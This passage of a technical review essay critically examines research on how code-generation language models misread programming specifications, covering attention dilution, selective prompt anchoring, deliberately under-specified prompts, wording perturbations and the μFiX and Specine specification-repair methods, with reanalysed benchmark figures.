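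Their results by prompt length have a similar weakness. The models solved 74.3% of the HumanEval tasks with the shortest prompts and 30.8% of those with the longest, which Tian and Zhang also attribute to dilution. In the equal-weight calculation, though, a longer prompt keeps a larger share of the attention. Each requirement gets a smaller share, but only because attention is also spread over the rest of the specification. Long descriptions also tend to belong to harder tasks, so difficulty may explain part of the drop.

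### Amplifying the description

The remedy that Tian and Zhang propose, selective prompt anchoring (SPA), is a better test because it changes the words' influence and leaves the text alone. At each step, the model processes the prompt twice, once as written and once with the chosen words replaced by neutral placeholders. Each pass gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit. The difference between the two passes shows how strongly the chosen words favor each token, and SPA enlarges this difference:

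new logits = masked logits + ω × (original logits − masked logits)

The anchoring strength, ω, is 0 when the chosen words have no influence and 1 for the model's ordinary output. The formula extrapolates linearly from these two known points to values above 1, so it only approximates the output of a model that focused more on those words.

Suppose CodeLlama is about to write a list of vowels, and the logits are 2.0 for the uppercase list and 2.2 for the lowercase one, so it writes the lowercase list. With the description masked, the logits are 0.5 and 2.0. The description therefore raises the uppercase logit by 1.5 and the lowercase logit by 0.2, which isn't enough to put uppercase ahead. At ω = 1.25, the new logits are 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 = 2.375 for uppercase and 2.0 + 1.25 × 0.2 = 2.25 for lowercase, so CodeLlama writes the uppercase list.

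Tian and Zhang tuned ω on a fifth of the tasks and measured Pass@1 on the rest, rotating through all five fifths. These are the HumanEval results, in percent:

| Model | Without SPA | SPA on every task | SPA only after a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 15.3 | 18.3 | 20.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 66.4 | 69.5 | 70.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 75.6 | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 33.6 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
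| StarCoder2 | 67.7 | 72.1 | 75.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 81.7 | 84.7 | 86.2 |

The paper's headline gain of 12.9 points, for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, comes from the last column. There, the original program first runs on tests from the benchmark, and SPA is used only if it fails, so SPA can't break a program that already passes. With SPA on every task, the gain is 7.6 points. The 5.3-point difference implies that amplifying the description broke a correct program on about one problem in 20.

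The version that applies SPA only after a failure gives the model a second attempt at the problems it failed, but none of the five competing methods in the paper's comparison is a plain second attempt. The average gain of 4.7 points with SPA on every task is more convincing, because it involves no second attempt and no test results.

SPA doesn't change the attention weights, so its gains suggest that the description had too little influence on some programs but don't show why. PASTA, an earlier method that does edit those weights, gained only 1.2 points on HumanEval with three older models, compared with 7.3 for SPA. But PASTA also depends on finding the right attention heads to edit, so its weak result doesn't rule out attention as the cause.

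The gains give the hypothesis mixed support. With SPA on for every task, Pass@1 rose by 1.1 points on the HumanEval tasks with the shortest prompts and by 11.7 on those with the longest, although the long-prompt tasks also had far more room to improve. SPA did not improve Llama 3.1's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test whose answers are too short to dilute attention to the prompt. But the average gain on LiveCodeBench, whose contest problems usually need longer programs than HumanEval's, was only 1.9 points, even though SPA was applied only after a failed test. Tian and Zhang's explanation is that SPA can't help a model that lacks the ability to solve the task.

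Amplifying only the words that Kou and colleagues' programmers had marked as essential raised Pass@1 on HumanEval by an average of 3.7 points, while amplifying the whole description raised it by 5.5. Of all the results, this one fits the hypothesis least well, because if models fail by neglecting essential words, amplifying just those words should work best. Tian and Zhang suggest that a model needs different words at different steps, so constantly amplifying a few of them can distract it. They also point out that apparently empty tokens, such as separators, can help a model generate correctly. On either explanation, neglected keywords alone don't account for the models' errors.

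### Moving the overlooked sentence

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, changed the specification itself. They gave 497 Python and Java tasks, drawn from an extended HumanEval and from open-source projects, to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0, and kept the programs that ran but returned wrong answers. Four of the researchers compared each program with a correct one and worked out what the model had missed.

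If the model seemed to have overlooked part of the description, the researchers moved that part earlier or later. If moving it would have changed the meaning, they left it in place and added "note that" beside it. The model then wrote a new program at temperature zero. They accepted position as a cause of the mistake only if the new program passed every test.

This happened for 18 tasks, 12 with Gemini and 6 with GPT-4. The researchers confirmed 292 causes of mistakes in total, so position accounted for about 6%. Confusing wording accounted for 143, or 49%. The researchers counted only successful edits, so the results don't show how often moving a sentence fails to help.

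One of the 18 tasks was to count the vowels in a word. The description listed a, e, i, o and u, then said that y is also a vowel, but only at the end of a word. Gemini's program counted every y as a vowel and then subtracted one if the word ended in y, which is almost the reverse of the rule. The researchers moved the sentence about y ahead of the list of vowels and changed no other words. Gemini's new program followed the rule and passed the tests. (It still isn't quite right. It checks whether the first y in the word is the last letter, so it miscounts "yearly", an implementation error that the tests missed.)

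This is stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and errors. Moving a sentence keeps all the information in the specification, so the original failure can't be due to a missing requirement. The model could evidently write a program that passes, so something about how it processed the original order caused the failure.

The cause is harder to identify. Chen, Li and colleagues attribute the vowel mistake to a lack of attention, but they didn't measure attention. The first program contains a special case for a final y, so the sentence clearly had some influence on the code. The model seems to have misinterpreted the rule rather than overlooked it.

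The experiment also lacks a control for the effect of changing the prompt at all. Even at temperature zero, almost any change can lead to a different program, which might pass by chance. Moving an irrelevant sentence, or putting "note that" beside a requirement the model had already met, might have fixed some of the 18 tasks too. The study doesn't report how many correct programs the same edits would have broken. The researchers also chose each edit after seeing the failed program and a correct one, which a developer writing a new specification can't do.

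### Reasoning models and extra requirements

Most of these experiments used models from before 2025, which usually began writing the program right away. Newer models often reason at length first. This puts more text between the specification and the code, but the model can also restate the requirements just before it writes the code.

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) measured attention to the constraints in general instructions, with and without a reasoning step. When reasoning made a model worse at following the instructions, the model generally paid less attention to the constraints while writing its answer. This agrees with the hypothesis. However, reasoning also lengthens the text, so some of the drop comes from attention being spread over more tokens.

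Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found the opposite pattern. They took problems a model had already solved and added five constraints that its successful answer met, such as its length or method, so repeating that answer would satisfy them all. Yet on coding problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved only 92.6% of the problems it had solved before, and GPT-4.1 mini solved 50.8%. Across seven models, failed answers to math problems had more attention on the constraints than successful ones. The measure corrects for the constraints' share of the text, so dilution doesn't explain the difference.

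The two findings concern different failures. In *When Thinking Fails*, models broke the constraints, whereas Qi and colleagues counted wrong solutions, including those that obeyed every constraint. Because attention weights add up to 1, extra attention to a word limit can leave less for the problem itself. The extra attention may also be a result of the model's difficulty, since the gap was widest near the end of the answer, where a model struggling to meet a word limit would be most likely to refer back to it. In either case, more attention to a requirement doesn't reliably mean a better program.

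When Xiang raised the attention weights on an instruction, small models followed it more often but also began to repeat it in their output. In multi-turn conversations, a boost that grew with the length of the text worked no better than a constant boost of the same average size. If dilution were the main problem, the growing boost should have worked better.

Position also has a less consistent effect than the 18 repaired programs might suggest. Chen, Li and colleagues advise developers to put critical functionality early in a specification. Qi and colleagues tested a similar change with six models on math problems, placing added constraints before the problem instead of after it. Three models kept more of their successes and three kept fewer, with changes from a gain of 3.5 percentage points to a loss of 6. Restating the problem without constraints, at the same length as the version with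 them, did less harm than adding constraints, so the extra requirements hurt these models more than the extra words did.

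## Removing or blurring parts of a specification

Qi and colleagues found that extra requirements can do harm, so removing some might help. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* by deliberately damaging specifications. The damage mostly lowered scores on short problems, but on long contest problems it fixed nearly as many programs as it broke. They conclude that precise wording can mislead a model into using the wrong method. If so, rewriting a specification to be more precise could make it worse.

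### Three kinds of damage

The researchers used all of HumanEval and 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-5-mini wrote up to three altered versions of each problem. One had vaguer words, one had a constraint removed, and one had formatting noise such as typos and missing punctuation. All versions kept the original tests.

One HumanEval problem is to write a function called "intersperse" that inserts a number "between every two consecutive elements" of a list. In the vaguer version, the function is called "place_between" and puts a "filler" between "neighboring entries". The version with a constraint removed omits where in the list the number goes. Both of these versions keep the worked example, in which inserting 4 into [1,2,3] gives [1,4,2,4,3]. The noisy version misspells a parameter and drops a colon.

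The "vaguer" version of this problem keeps all the information in the original, so it is close to an information-preserving rewrite. Removing the constraint takes information out of the text, though the example still shows where the number goes.

Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, checked whether each edit had made only the intended kind of change. It approved at least 99% of the vaguer and noisy versions, 89% of the constraint removals on HumanEval and 85% of those on LiveCodeBench. It rated only 61% of the LiveCodeBench removals as something a developer might write. Three researchers reviewed a sample of 100 edits and agreed with 97% of the model's judgments on the kind of change and 86% of those on naturalness. About one in seven LiveCodeBench removals may therefore not isolate the effect of a single missing constraint.

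Ten models each wrote one program per version at temperature zero. Eight were open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, and the strongest two were GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. These are the averages of their results:

| Version | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Pass@1) | 73.1% | 24.4% |
| Constraint removed | −11.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Vaguer words | −7.1 points | −0.2 points |
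| Formatting noise | −1.1 points | −0.4 points |

Nearly half of the HumanEval loss from vaguer wording came from renaming the functions. Rewording only the descriptions lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and renaming the functions as well lowered them by another 3.2. Claude Sonnet 4 lost nothing until the names changed. Akli and colleagues suspect that models use a function's name to recall a memorized solution. But a name like "intersperse" is also part of the specification, so a vaguer name removes information.

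### Why LiveCodeBench scores barely moved

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to redundancy. A LiveCodeBench problem has a long description, constraints, input and output formats, and worked examples. Much of this information appears more than once, so a model can often recover a deleted detail from another part of the text.

One altered problem concerns "k-avoiding" arrays, in which no two different elements add up to k. The program must find the smallest possible sum of such an array, given its length. The original specifies "distinct positive" integers, and the altered version drops those two words. Taken literally, the altered problem has no answer, because negative numbers can make the sum as low as you like. But an example in the altered version still gives 18 for a length of 5 and k = 4, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6. A careful reader can work out both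 missing words from this, because negative numbers would allow a lower sum, and so would repeats, since five 1s add up to only 5.

The researchers also measured how each model's last layer distributed its attention. On HumanEval, 60% to 86% went to the description. On LiveCodeBench, 30% to 50% went to the input and output format and the examples, which the edits generally left intact. This fits the redundancy account but adds little support, because each part's share of attention depends partly on its length, as with attention dilution. A more direct test would be to delete the examples as well and see whether the other edits then do more harm.

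The benchmarks also differ in what can be deleted. In "intersperse", the deleted phrase is the core of the task. Many LiveCodeBench constraints only give the range of possible inputs, such as 1 ≤ C ≤ 10⁹. Deleting such a line doesn't change the correct output for any valid input, so the edit can be harmless even if nothing else in the text repeats the information. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 54 LiveCodeBench problems only after a constraint was deleted. In 36 of them, Akli and colleagues classified the deleted constraint as a range of values or a limit on size.

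Starting scores also limit how far performance can drop. The models solved 73% of the HumanEval problems but only 24% of the LiveCodeBench ones, so they had far fewer correct solutions to lose on LiveCodeBench.

### Fixes and breakages behind the average

Akli and colleagues therefore compared the results problem by problem. A fail-to-pass flip is a problem that the model failed with the original specification and solved with the altered one. A pass-to-fail flip is the reverse. The change in score depends only on the difference between the two counts:

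change in Pass@1 = (fail-to-pass − pass-to-fail) / number of problems

With vaguer wording, GPT-5-mini failed 62 LiveCodeBench problems it had previously solved and solved 62 it had previously failed. Its score therefore stayed the same, even though the outcome changed on 124 of the 1,055 problems.

The next table adds up the flips for all ten models. The paper doesn't separately count flips from formatting noise, but its overall totals for LiveCodeBench exceed the other two rows by 296 and 338. Those remainders match the 0.4-point drop the researchers measured for noise.

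| Version | HumanEval, fail to pass | HumanEval, pass to fail | LiveCodeBench, fail to pass | LiveCodeBench, pass to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint removed | 47 | 240 | 294 | 387 |
| Vaguer words | 79 | 195 | 411 | 430 |
| Formatting noise | not reported | not reported | 296 | 338 |

The paper describes the LiveCodeBench flips as balanced, with 0.99 fixes per breakage for vaguer words and 0.89 for removed constraints. These figures are averages of the ten models' ratios. Dividing total fixes by total breakages gives 0.96 and 0.76, so removing a constraint broke about four programs for every three it fixed.

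Much of this balance follows from the starting scores. On LiveCodeBench, the models initially failed about three problems for each one they solved, so many failures could become successes. On HumanEval, they had few failures to fix. The models lost problems they had already solved at similar rates on both benchmarks. Vaguer wording turned 16% of these successes into failures on HumanEval and 17% on LiveCodeBench, while removing a constraint did so for 20% on HumanEval and 15% on LiveCodeBench.

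By this measure, the richer specifications did not visibly protect against vaguer words and protected only a little against missing constraints. Redundancy may still help. Successes on harder problems are probably more fragile, and the extra information could be offsetting that fragility, but the flip counts can't separate the two effects.

The noisy versions are a useful control, which the experiment with moved sentences lacked. Typos and broken punctuation shouldn't change a specification's meaning, yet they fixed 296 programs, about as many as removing a constraint did. Many of the other fixes may therefore be unrelated to the particular words that changed. Vaguer words fixed 115 more programs than noise but also broke 92 more.

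Weak tests probably don't explain the fixes. The tests ran 91% of the lines in the newly passing programs, about the same as in the programs that passed only with the original specification.

### A deleted bound and the right algorithm

The paper's main example of a helpful deletion is a problem about a road network. There is exactly one route between any two cities, and the program must find the shortest journey that visits them all, starting and ending anywhere. AtCoder's *Tree and Hamilton Path 2 Editorial*, the contest site's official solution, derives this formula:

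shortest journey = 2 × total length of the roads − longest route between two cities

A round trip has to use every road twice. A traveler who doesn't need to return skips the route from the last city back to the first, so the best plan starts and ends at the two cities farthest apart.

Suppose three roads, with lengths 2, 3 and 4, lead out from one city. Their total length is 9 and the longest route is 3 + 4 = 7. The shortest journey is twice the total length minus the longest route, which is 18 − 7 = 11. The program written from the original specification subtracted the longest single road instead, which gives 18 − 4 = 14. The altered specification left out the line 1 ≤ C ≤ 10⁹, which limits the length of each road. With this version, the model wrote a program that found the longest route correctly and passed the tests.

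Akli and colleagues argue that the bound, together with the note "Beware overflow" in an example, led the model to the wrong formula. (Overflow happens when a number is too large for the space a program reserves for it.) When every road has a positive length, the formula works only if there is a single road. Akli and colleagues say it is correct for star graphs, networks in which every road leads out from one central city, but it fails on the three-road network above, which is a star.

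The edit removed the bound but left the warning about large numbers. It is also unclear why that warning would make a model confuse a road with a route.

The original program doesn't seem to reflect a misreading either. It tries to compute the shortest journey, as the text asks, but uses a bad algorithm, so the error is in the implementation. It returned 14 on an example whose answer the specification gave as 11. Running that public test would have exposed the mistake without any change to the specification.

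In another example, you hold several currencies and can exchange each one only for the next in the list. The program must find the most you can end up with in the last currency. If you start with only four units of the first of three currencies, and each exchange turns two units into one, you get two units of the second currency and then one of the third. The original program worked through the exchanges in reverse order, so it tried to exchange the second currency before there was any, and ended with none of the third.

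When the altered version called the countries "entities" and the currency a "resource", the model worked forward and got the right answer. Akli and colleagues suggest that the model associates "currency" with financial calculations that run backward. This is possible, but one pair of programs isn't enough to show that the word caused the difference.

### The proposed causes

The researchers assigned causes to two sets of LiveCodeBench fixes, meaning problems that a model solved only with the altered specification. The first set was the 52 problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved with vaguer words, and the second was the 54 that Claude Sonnet 4 solved with constraints removed.

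| Edit and model | Proposed reason for the fix | Share of fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer words, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | New variable names no longer triggered a memorized wrong solution | 27% |
| | General terms led to a standard algorithm | 27% |
| | A new function name led to a rewritten program | 13% |
| | Less specific wording allowed a simpler method | 10% |
| | A reworded input description corrected how the program read its input | 10% |
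| | A reworded constraint made a limit clearer | 8% |
| | Unclear or chance | 6% |
| Constraint removed, Claude Sonnet 4 | The constraint had triggered wrong input parsing | 39% |
| | The constraint had triggered a memorized but wrong algorithm | 35% |
| | The constraint had led to a faulty optimization | 17% |
| | No link found | 7% |
| | The constraint had triggered a memorized template | 2% |

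Input parsing turns the text a program receives into usable values. A list might arrive as "1 2 3" or as "[1, 2, 3]". If a program splits the second form at the spaces, its first piece is "[1,", which isn't a number. Akli and colleagues report that a line such as 1 ≤ nums[i] ≤ 10⁵ led Claude to write code for the wrong input form in 21 cases. Its algorithm was right each time, so any misreading concerned the input format and not the task itself.

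In four of Qwen's fixes, the altered wording made a limit clearer than in the original, so those cases support careful wording rather than vagueness.

The researchers assigned all these causes after seeing which programs passed, and only where the change had helped, so some matches probably arose by chance, as with Kou and colleagues' word scores. Vaguer words also broke 35 of Qwen's programs. If new variable names free a model from memorized solutions, a complete account should also explain why new names so often make it fail. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the highest ratio of fixes to breakages of the ten models, so its results aren't typical.

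The formatting-noise control suggests that the researchers attributed too few fixes to chance. They linked the fix to the deleted text in all but four of Claude's 54 cases. But across the ten models, formatting noise fixed as many programs as removing constraints did. Unless typos also disrupt misleading cues, far more than four of the 54 fixes probably came simply from changing the prompt.

### Whether the same words mislead several models

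A misleading word should affect more than one model, and Akli and colleagues found some overlap. With vaguer words, 69 LiveCodeBench problems went from fail to pass in at least two models, and 15 did so in at least three. But the ten models had 411 fixes in total, so some would fall on the same problems by chance. The paper doesn't estimate how many, but its counts of changed results are enough for a rough calculation.

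Assume that each model's fixes fall at random on the 1,055 problems, independently of the other models' fixes. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had 52 fixes, so it has a 4.9% chance of fixing any given problem. For CodeLlama-7B, with 18 fixes, the chance is 1.7%. Combining the chances for all ten models gives a 67.2% probability that a problem improves in no model and a 27.3% probability that it improves in exactly one. The remaining 5.5% is the probability of two or more, which comes to about 58 problems. The same method gives the other expected values:

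| Version | Improved in two or more models: expected | Reported | Improved in three or more models: expected | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer words | 58 | 69 | 6 | 15 |
| Constraint removed | 31 | 27 | 2 | 3 |

For removed constraints, the overlap between models is about what chance would produce, so it is not evidence that particular constraints mislead models in general. For vaguer words, 69 is also within the normal range of chance variation around the expected 58. Only the number of problems that improved in three or more models, 15, is higher than chance would normally produce.

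Misleading words may not explain even this excess. The calculation assumes that every problem is equally likely to flip, but problems that are very easy or far too hard for a model hardly ever flip, while borderline ones may flip after almost any edit. If a quarter of the problems never flip in any model, the expected numbers for vaguer words rise to about 72 and 10, which would make the 15 reported cases only slightly surprising.

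The 69 problems that improved in several models do look borderline. On these problems, other models went from passing to failing 50 times, or 0.72 times per problem, compared with 0.41 across the whole benchmark. That rate should have been lower than the benchmark's if the original wording had been misleading models generally.

The paper also reports that fixes outnumber breakages by 3.08 to 1 on the 69 problems. But the researchers selected only problems with at least two fixes, so a high ratio was almost guaranteed. They also highlight 47 cases, 33 with vaguer words and 14 with a removed constraint, in which at least two models improved and none got worse. In some of these cases the original wording may really be misleading, but the data don't show which.

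A stronger test would generate many programs from the original specification and from several rewordings of it. If "currency" is misleading, the success rate should be lower for every version that contains the word, whatever replaces it in the others. Akli and colleagues describe their study as exploratory and say that controlled experiments are needed to confirm a cause.

### Changed wording and lost information

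Earlier studies mostly used short problems and reported harm. The size of the harm depended heavily on whether the edit removed information.

*ReCode* (2022) introduced more than 30 kinds of edit meant to preserve a prompt's meaning, including changes to descriptions, function names and code format. *NLPerturbator* (2024) surveyed 52 people who had used language models for coding about which variations occur in practice, and kept 18 kinds, such as typos, repeated words and requests phrased as questions. Across six open models, these edits lowered Pass@1 by an average of only 0.9 points on both HumanEval and MBPP. The largest drop in the study was a relative 21.2%, when phrasing requests as questions lowered the score of InCoder, the weakest model, from 19.7% to 15.6% on MBPP.

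A small average effect can hide striking failures here too. StarCoder wrote a correct program to count the distinct characters in a text "regardless of case", but when the word "it" appeared twice in the description, its new program no longer ignored case. When a request to check whether a number is odd began with "Can you", WizardCoder's program returned True for even numbers and False for odd ones. Both requirements were still in the text, so these failures fit misperception better than the road-network example does. However, they also show that an irrelevant change can cause or remove an apparent misreading.

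Some other edits have also raised scores. *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025) tested changes such as adding irrelevant constraints and moving a problem to an equivalent setting. Akli and colleagues cite this work as finding that retelling a coding problem as a story raised accuracy by up to 35.3% in some models.

Removing information does much more damage. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 make HumanEval and MBPP descriptions incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, and five researchers reviewed the results. In an MBPP task about the volume of a triangular prism, the incomplete version left out "triangular", and the program generated from it expected the base area as an input. On HumanEval, incomplete descriptions lowered the Pass@1 of seven models by an average of 22 points, about twice the loss that Akli and colleagues found. One reason may be that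 these edits could leave out more than one requirement.

GPT-4's score on HumanEval fell from 73.8% to 6.7% when the descriptions contradicted themselves. The tests still required the original behavior, so a model could read the description correctly and still fail by following the other half of the contradiction. The models were also poor at noticing such defects. When Larbi and colleagues asked them whether descriptions were clear, the best result on HumanEval was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

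In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) gave Akli and colleagues' underspecified versions of the problems to three other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. Pass@1 fell by 5.0 to 12.7 points on a version of HumanEval with more tests and by 2.3 to 2.9 points on 182 recent LiveCodeBench problems. As a share of each model's original score, the losses were 5% to 15% on HumanEval and 7% to 10% on LiveCodeBench, so much of the apparent difference between the benchmarks again comes from their different starting scores.

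The losses were far larger on MBPP, where Richter and Papadakis used the incomplete descriptions from Larbi and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5's Pass@1 fell from 79.7% to 39.1%. Richter and Papadakis attribute the smaller losses on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench to the worked examples in those specifications, which partly make up for the missing text. The difference supports the idea that redundancy helps, although the MBPP edits may also have removed more. Extra attempts helped little. When Claude wrote 25 programs per task, at least one passed for 47.6% of the incomplete MBPP descriptions, compared with 85.2% of the originals.

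## Specine: recovering the model's reading from its code

Akli and colleagues changed specifications without knowing what, if anything, the model had misread. A research group at Tianjin University tries to find out first, using methods that reconstruct the model's reading, compare it with the specification and change the text where the two differ. The first method, μFiX, relies mainly on the model's explanations of the examples in the specification, while its successor, Specine, relies on the model's code.

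### μFiX and the hidden answers

*Fixing Large Language Models' Specification Misunderstanding for Better Code Generation* (Tian, Chen and Zhang, 2023) presented μFiX and later appeared at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2025. One of its test problems, from HumanEval, is to return the sum of a number's digits in binary. An example gives 1 as the output for 1000. The correct program adds the decimal digits, 1 + 0 + 0 + 0, and writes the total in binary. A reader who skipped the example might convert 1000 to binary first, which gives 1111101000, and then add those digits to get 6.

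μFiX first has the model explain, step by step, how each example's input leads to its output. A wrong explanation can still end with the right output, because the model can copy it from the specification. μFiX therefore hides the outputs and has the model work them out again from its own explanation. If it gets a different answer, it has to correct the explanation. The explanation then goes into the prompt along with the specification, and the model writes the program.

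If the program fails the examples, the model summarizes its own code in plain language. μFiX treats this summary as an estimate of how the model actually read the specification, compares it with the explanation, and rewords the explanation to resolve the differences. In the binary problem, the summary mentioned digits, binary and a sum but got the relation between them wrong. The reworded explanation spelled out 1 + 0 + 0 + 0, and ChatGPT then wrote a correct program.

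With the mid-2023 version of ChatGPT, μFiX raised Pass@1 on HumanEval from 73.8% to 90.2%, while the best of 15 competing methods reached 82.3%. On 300 APPS problems, it raised the score from 16.3% to 35.7%, while the best competitor reached 25.0%. The main reported result is an average relative gain of 35.62% over the strongest competitor across two models and six benchmarks. Nearly half of that average comes from a single result on APPS with extra tests, where a small DeepSeek-Coder model went from 1.67% to 5.00% (5 problems to 15), a relative gain of 200%.

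The hidden-answer check contributed more to ChatGPT's APPS score than the code summary did. Removing the check and the correction that follows it lowered the score from 35.7% to 24.3%. Keeping the check but replacing the summary step with ordinary self-repair lowered it only to 30.7%.

The check is also better evidence of how the model read the specification than a failed program is, because it happens before the model has written any code that could be wrong. It isn't conclusive, since a model can understand a rule and make an arithmetic mistake, or reach the right output with the wrong rule. Tian and colleagues accept that no sound procedure exists for checking whether a model has understood a specification.

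To check whether the gain came from calling the model more often, they compared the first phase of μFiX with a method that made the same number of calls. That method used a structured planning prompt and chose among several programs with *CodeT*'s tests. μFiX's first phase had a relative gain of 11.45% over the planning prompt alone, compared with 3.65% for the other method.

### From code to a lifted specification

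Specine starts from the code. Tian and Chen built it from several agents, each a language model with its own instructions:

1. A coder agent writes a program from the specification.
2. A tester agent writes ordinary, extreme and large-scale tests from the same specification, without seeing the program.
3. Specine runs the program on the public and generated tests. If the program passes them all, Specine submits it. If it fails any, Specine treats the specification as misread.
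4. A lifter agent describes what the program does, in a form with fixed fields such as functional, input and output requirements. Its prompt contains the program but not the original specification.
5. An aligner agent compares this "lifted specification" with the original, then adds to the original using one or more of ten rules.
6. The coder writes a new program from the result. Specine keeps the additions if the new program does better on the tests.

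Specine repeats this for up to ten rounds and submits the best program it has found. The term "lifting" comes from work on compiled software, where a tool turns machine instructions back into a more readable form.

Suppose the specification is "return the distinct elements in descending order" and the program sorts in ascending order. The lifted specification would list ascending order under output requirements. The aligner could detect the difference and add to the original specification that the largest element comes first.

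Specine ranks programs by the share of public tests they pass and uses the generated tests only to break ties. A program that passes two of three public tests therefore replaces one that passes only one, even if it fails more of the generated tests. The search is greedy, meaning it keeps every improvement and builds on it.

The ten rules allow much more than restatement:

| Rule | What the aligner can write | Can it only restate the text? |
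|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The main goal of the task | Yes |
| Input requirements | Types, formats and limits of the input | Yes |
| Output requirements | Format, precision and order of the output | Yes |
| Key concepts | Explanations of important terms | Only if the text defines them |
| Background | Context and specialist knowledge | Only if the text includes it |
| Error handling | What to do with invalid input | Only if the text covers it |
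| APIs | Library functions to use | Only if the text names them |
| Examples with explanations | The steps from an example's input to its output | No, the model infers the steps |
| Edge cases | Three more tests written by the model | No |
| Hints or tips | Suggested algorithms or data structures | No |

Specine is therefore partly an information-adding method, and the model itself supplies the additions.

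### Two corrected programs

Tian and Chen's main example is a Codeforces problem with "two query types", or two kinds of request that the program must handle. GPT-4o-mini got these wrong in its first program. PairCoder, a competing method where one agent proposes plans and another writes and repairs the code, also made a logical error. Specine recovered a specification from the first program, compared it with the original specification, and added an explanation of what the two query types were for. The model then wrote a correct program.

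The researchers also tested the method with parts removed. Asking the model to align the specification without lifting one from the code led to another wrong program. When they kept the lifted specification but withheld the ten rules, the model wrote ten candidate specifications, none of which led to a correct program.

This example fits misperception well, because the original specification described both query types and explaining them was enough to fix the program. But it is a single problem that the researchers chose as an illustration. They ran the model at a temperature of 0.8 and don't report how often each approach succeeds on it.

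A second example, from CodeContests with Gemini-1.5, shows the rounds at work. The researchers tracked the share of private tests that the program passed:

| Stage | Rule that Specine kept | Private tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| First program | none | 0% |
| Round 1 | Purpose | 77.56% |
| Round 2 | Input requirements | 80.00% |
| Rounds 3 to 5 | none | no improvement |
| Round 6 | Hints or tips | 100% |

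The jump in the first round could well be a corrected misreading, since stating the purpose more clearly took the program from failing every test to passing most of them. But a program can also fail every test because of a crash or a misplaced line break. The second step raised the pass rate by about one test in 40, and sampling the model again with the same specification might do as much.

The last step is harder to attribute to a better reading of the specification. A program that passes 80% of the tests is probably solving roughly the right task, and the rule that completed it adds advice on algorithms or data structures. Tian and Chen conclude that the model now "fully perceives" the specification, but it may have interpreted the task correctly some rounds earlier and needed help solving it.

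### Results on contest problems

The main experiment tested four models from 2024 on 765 problems from APPS, CodeContests and xCodeEval. For APPS and CodeContests, Tian and Chen scored the solutions on both a smaller and a larger set of private tests, so they count the three sets of problems as five benchmarks.

Specine's ten competitors were a plain prompt, three prompting methods including μFiX, and six multi-agent systems. Specine and the other iterative methods could run for up to ten rounds. Specine had the highest Pass@1 in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The table compares it with the best competitor in each case. The CodeContests column uses the larger set of tests.

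| Model | APPS | CodeContests | xCodeEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 24.33% → 35.33% | 4.85% → 7.88% | 15.33% → 20.67% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 30.33% → 37.67% | 9.09% → 10.30% | 16.00% → 18.67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.00% → 56.33% | 11.52% → 17.58% | 31.67% → 38.67% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 55.67% → 65.33% | 32.73% → 36.36% | 34.00% → 38.67% |

The abstract reports that Specine improves on PairCoder, the most effective competitor, by an average of 29.60%. This figure is the mean of 20 relative gains. Specine's average Pass@1 is 28.2%, which is 5.3 percentage points higher than PairCoder's 22.9%. The largest relative gain, 86%, is with DeepSeek-Coder on CodeContests, where Specine solved 13 of 165 problems and PairCoder solved 7.

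Some of the individual leads are small. With Qwen2.5-Coder on CodeContests, Specine leads by two problems. Its Pass@1 had a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points across three runs, so chance could explain a lead of that size, but it can't easily explain a lead in every combination.

The examples in the APPS texts aren't in a form that a computer can run, so the researchers took three of each problem's private tests, gave them to the methods as public tests, and removed them from the scoring. The comparison is still fair between methods that use public tests, but the plain prompt didn't include this help.

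None of the ten methods compared with Specine simply samples repeatedly from the original specification with an equal number of attempts, the control that Olausson and colleagues used for self-repair. The plain prompt gets only one attempt. Specine used 20 to 27 times as many tokens as that attempt, depending on the model, so the same token budget would allow 20 or more programs from the original specification, with the same tests used to choose among them.

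This gap matters more because extra rounds raise scores. Going from one round to ten raised Specine's Pass@1 by a relative 48% on average, and the agent systems' scores by 13% to 45%. Some of that growth surely comes from having more programs to choose from. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that repeated sampling beat an agent with the same budget on contest problems, although it tested only one agent framework. But Specine used slightly fewer tokens than PairCoder with every model, so a larger budget doesn't explain its lead over PairCoder.

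### How much the diagnosis contributes

To measure what each part contributes, Tian and Chen removed or replaced the parts one at a time. They report the losses as relative percentages for each variant. Averaging the 20 Pass@1 scores puts the variants on a common scale with the competitors:

| Version | Average Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Specine | 28.2% |
| No generated tests | 25.6% |
| Ordinary test feedback in place of the lifted specification | 25.2% |
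| No public tests | 24.5% |
| Rules chosen at random, with no aligner | 24.2% |
| PairCoder | 22.9% |
| Lifted specification and aligner, but no rules | 21.7% |
| Plain prompt, one attempt | 16.6% |

The variant without an aligner applies randomly chosen rules and keeps whatever raises the test scores, without comparing the lifted specification with the original. It still achieves about two thirds of Specine's gain over a single plain attempt, and it beats PairCoder. The variant without the rules does compare the two specifications, but it scores lower than PairCoder.

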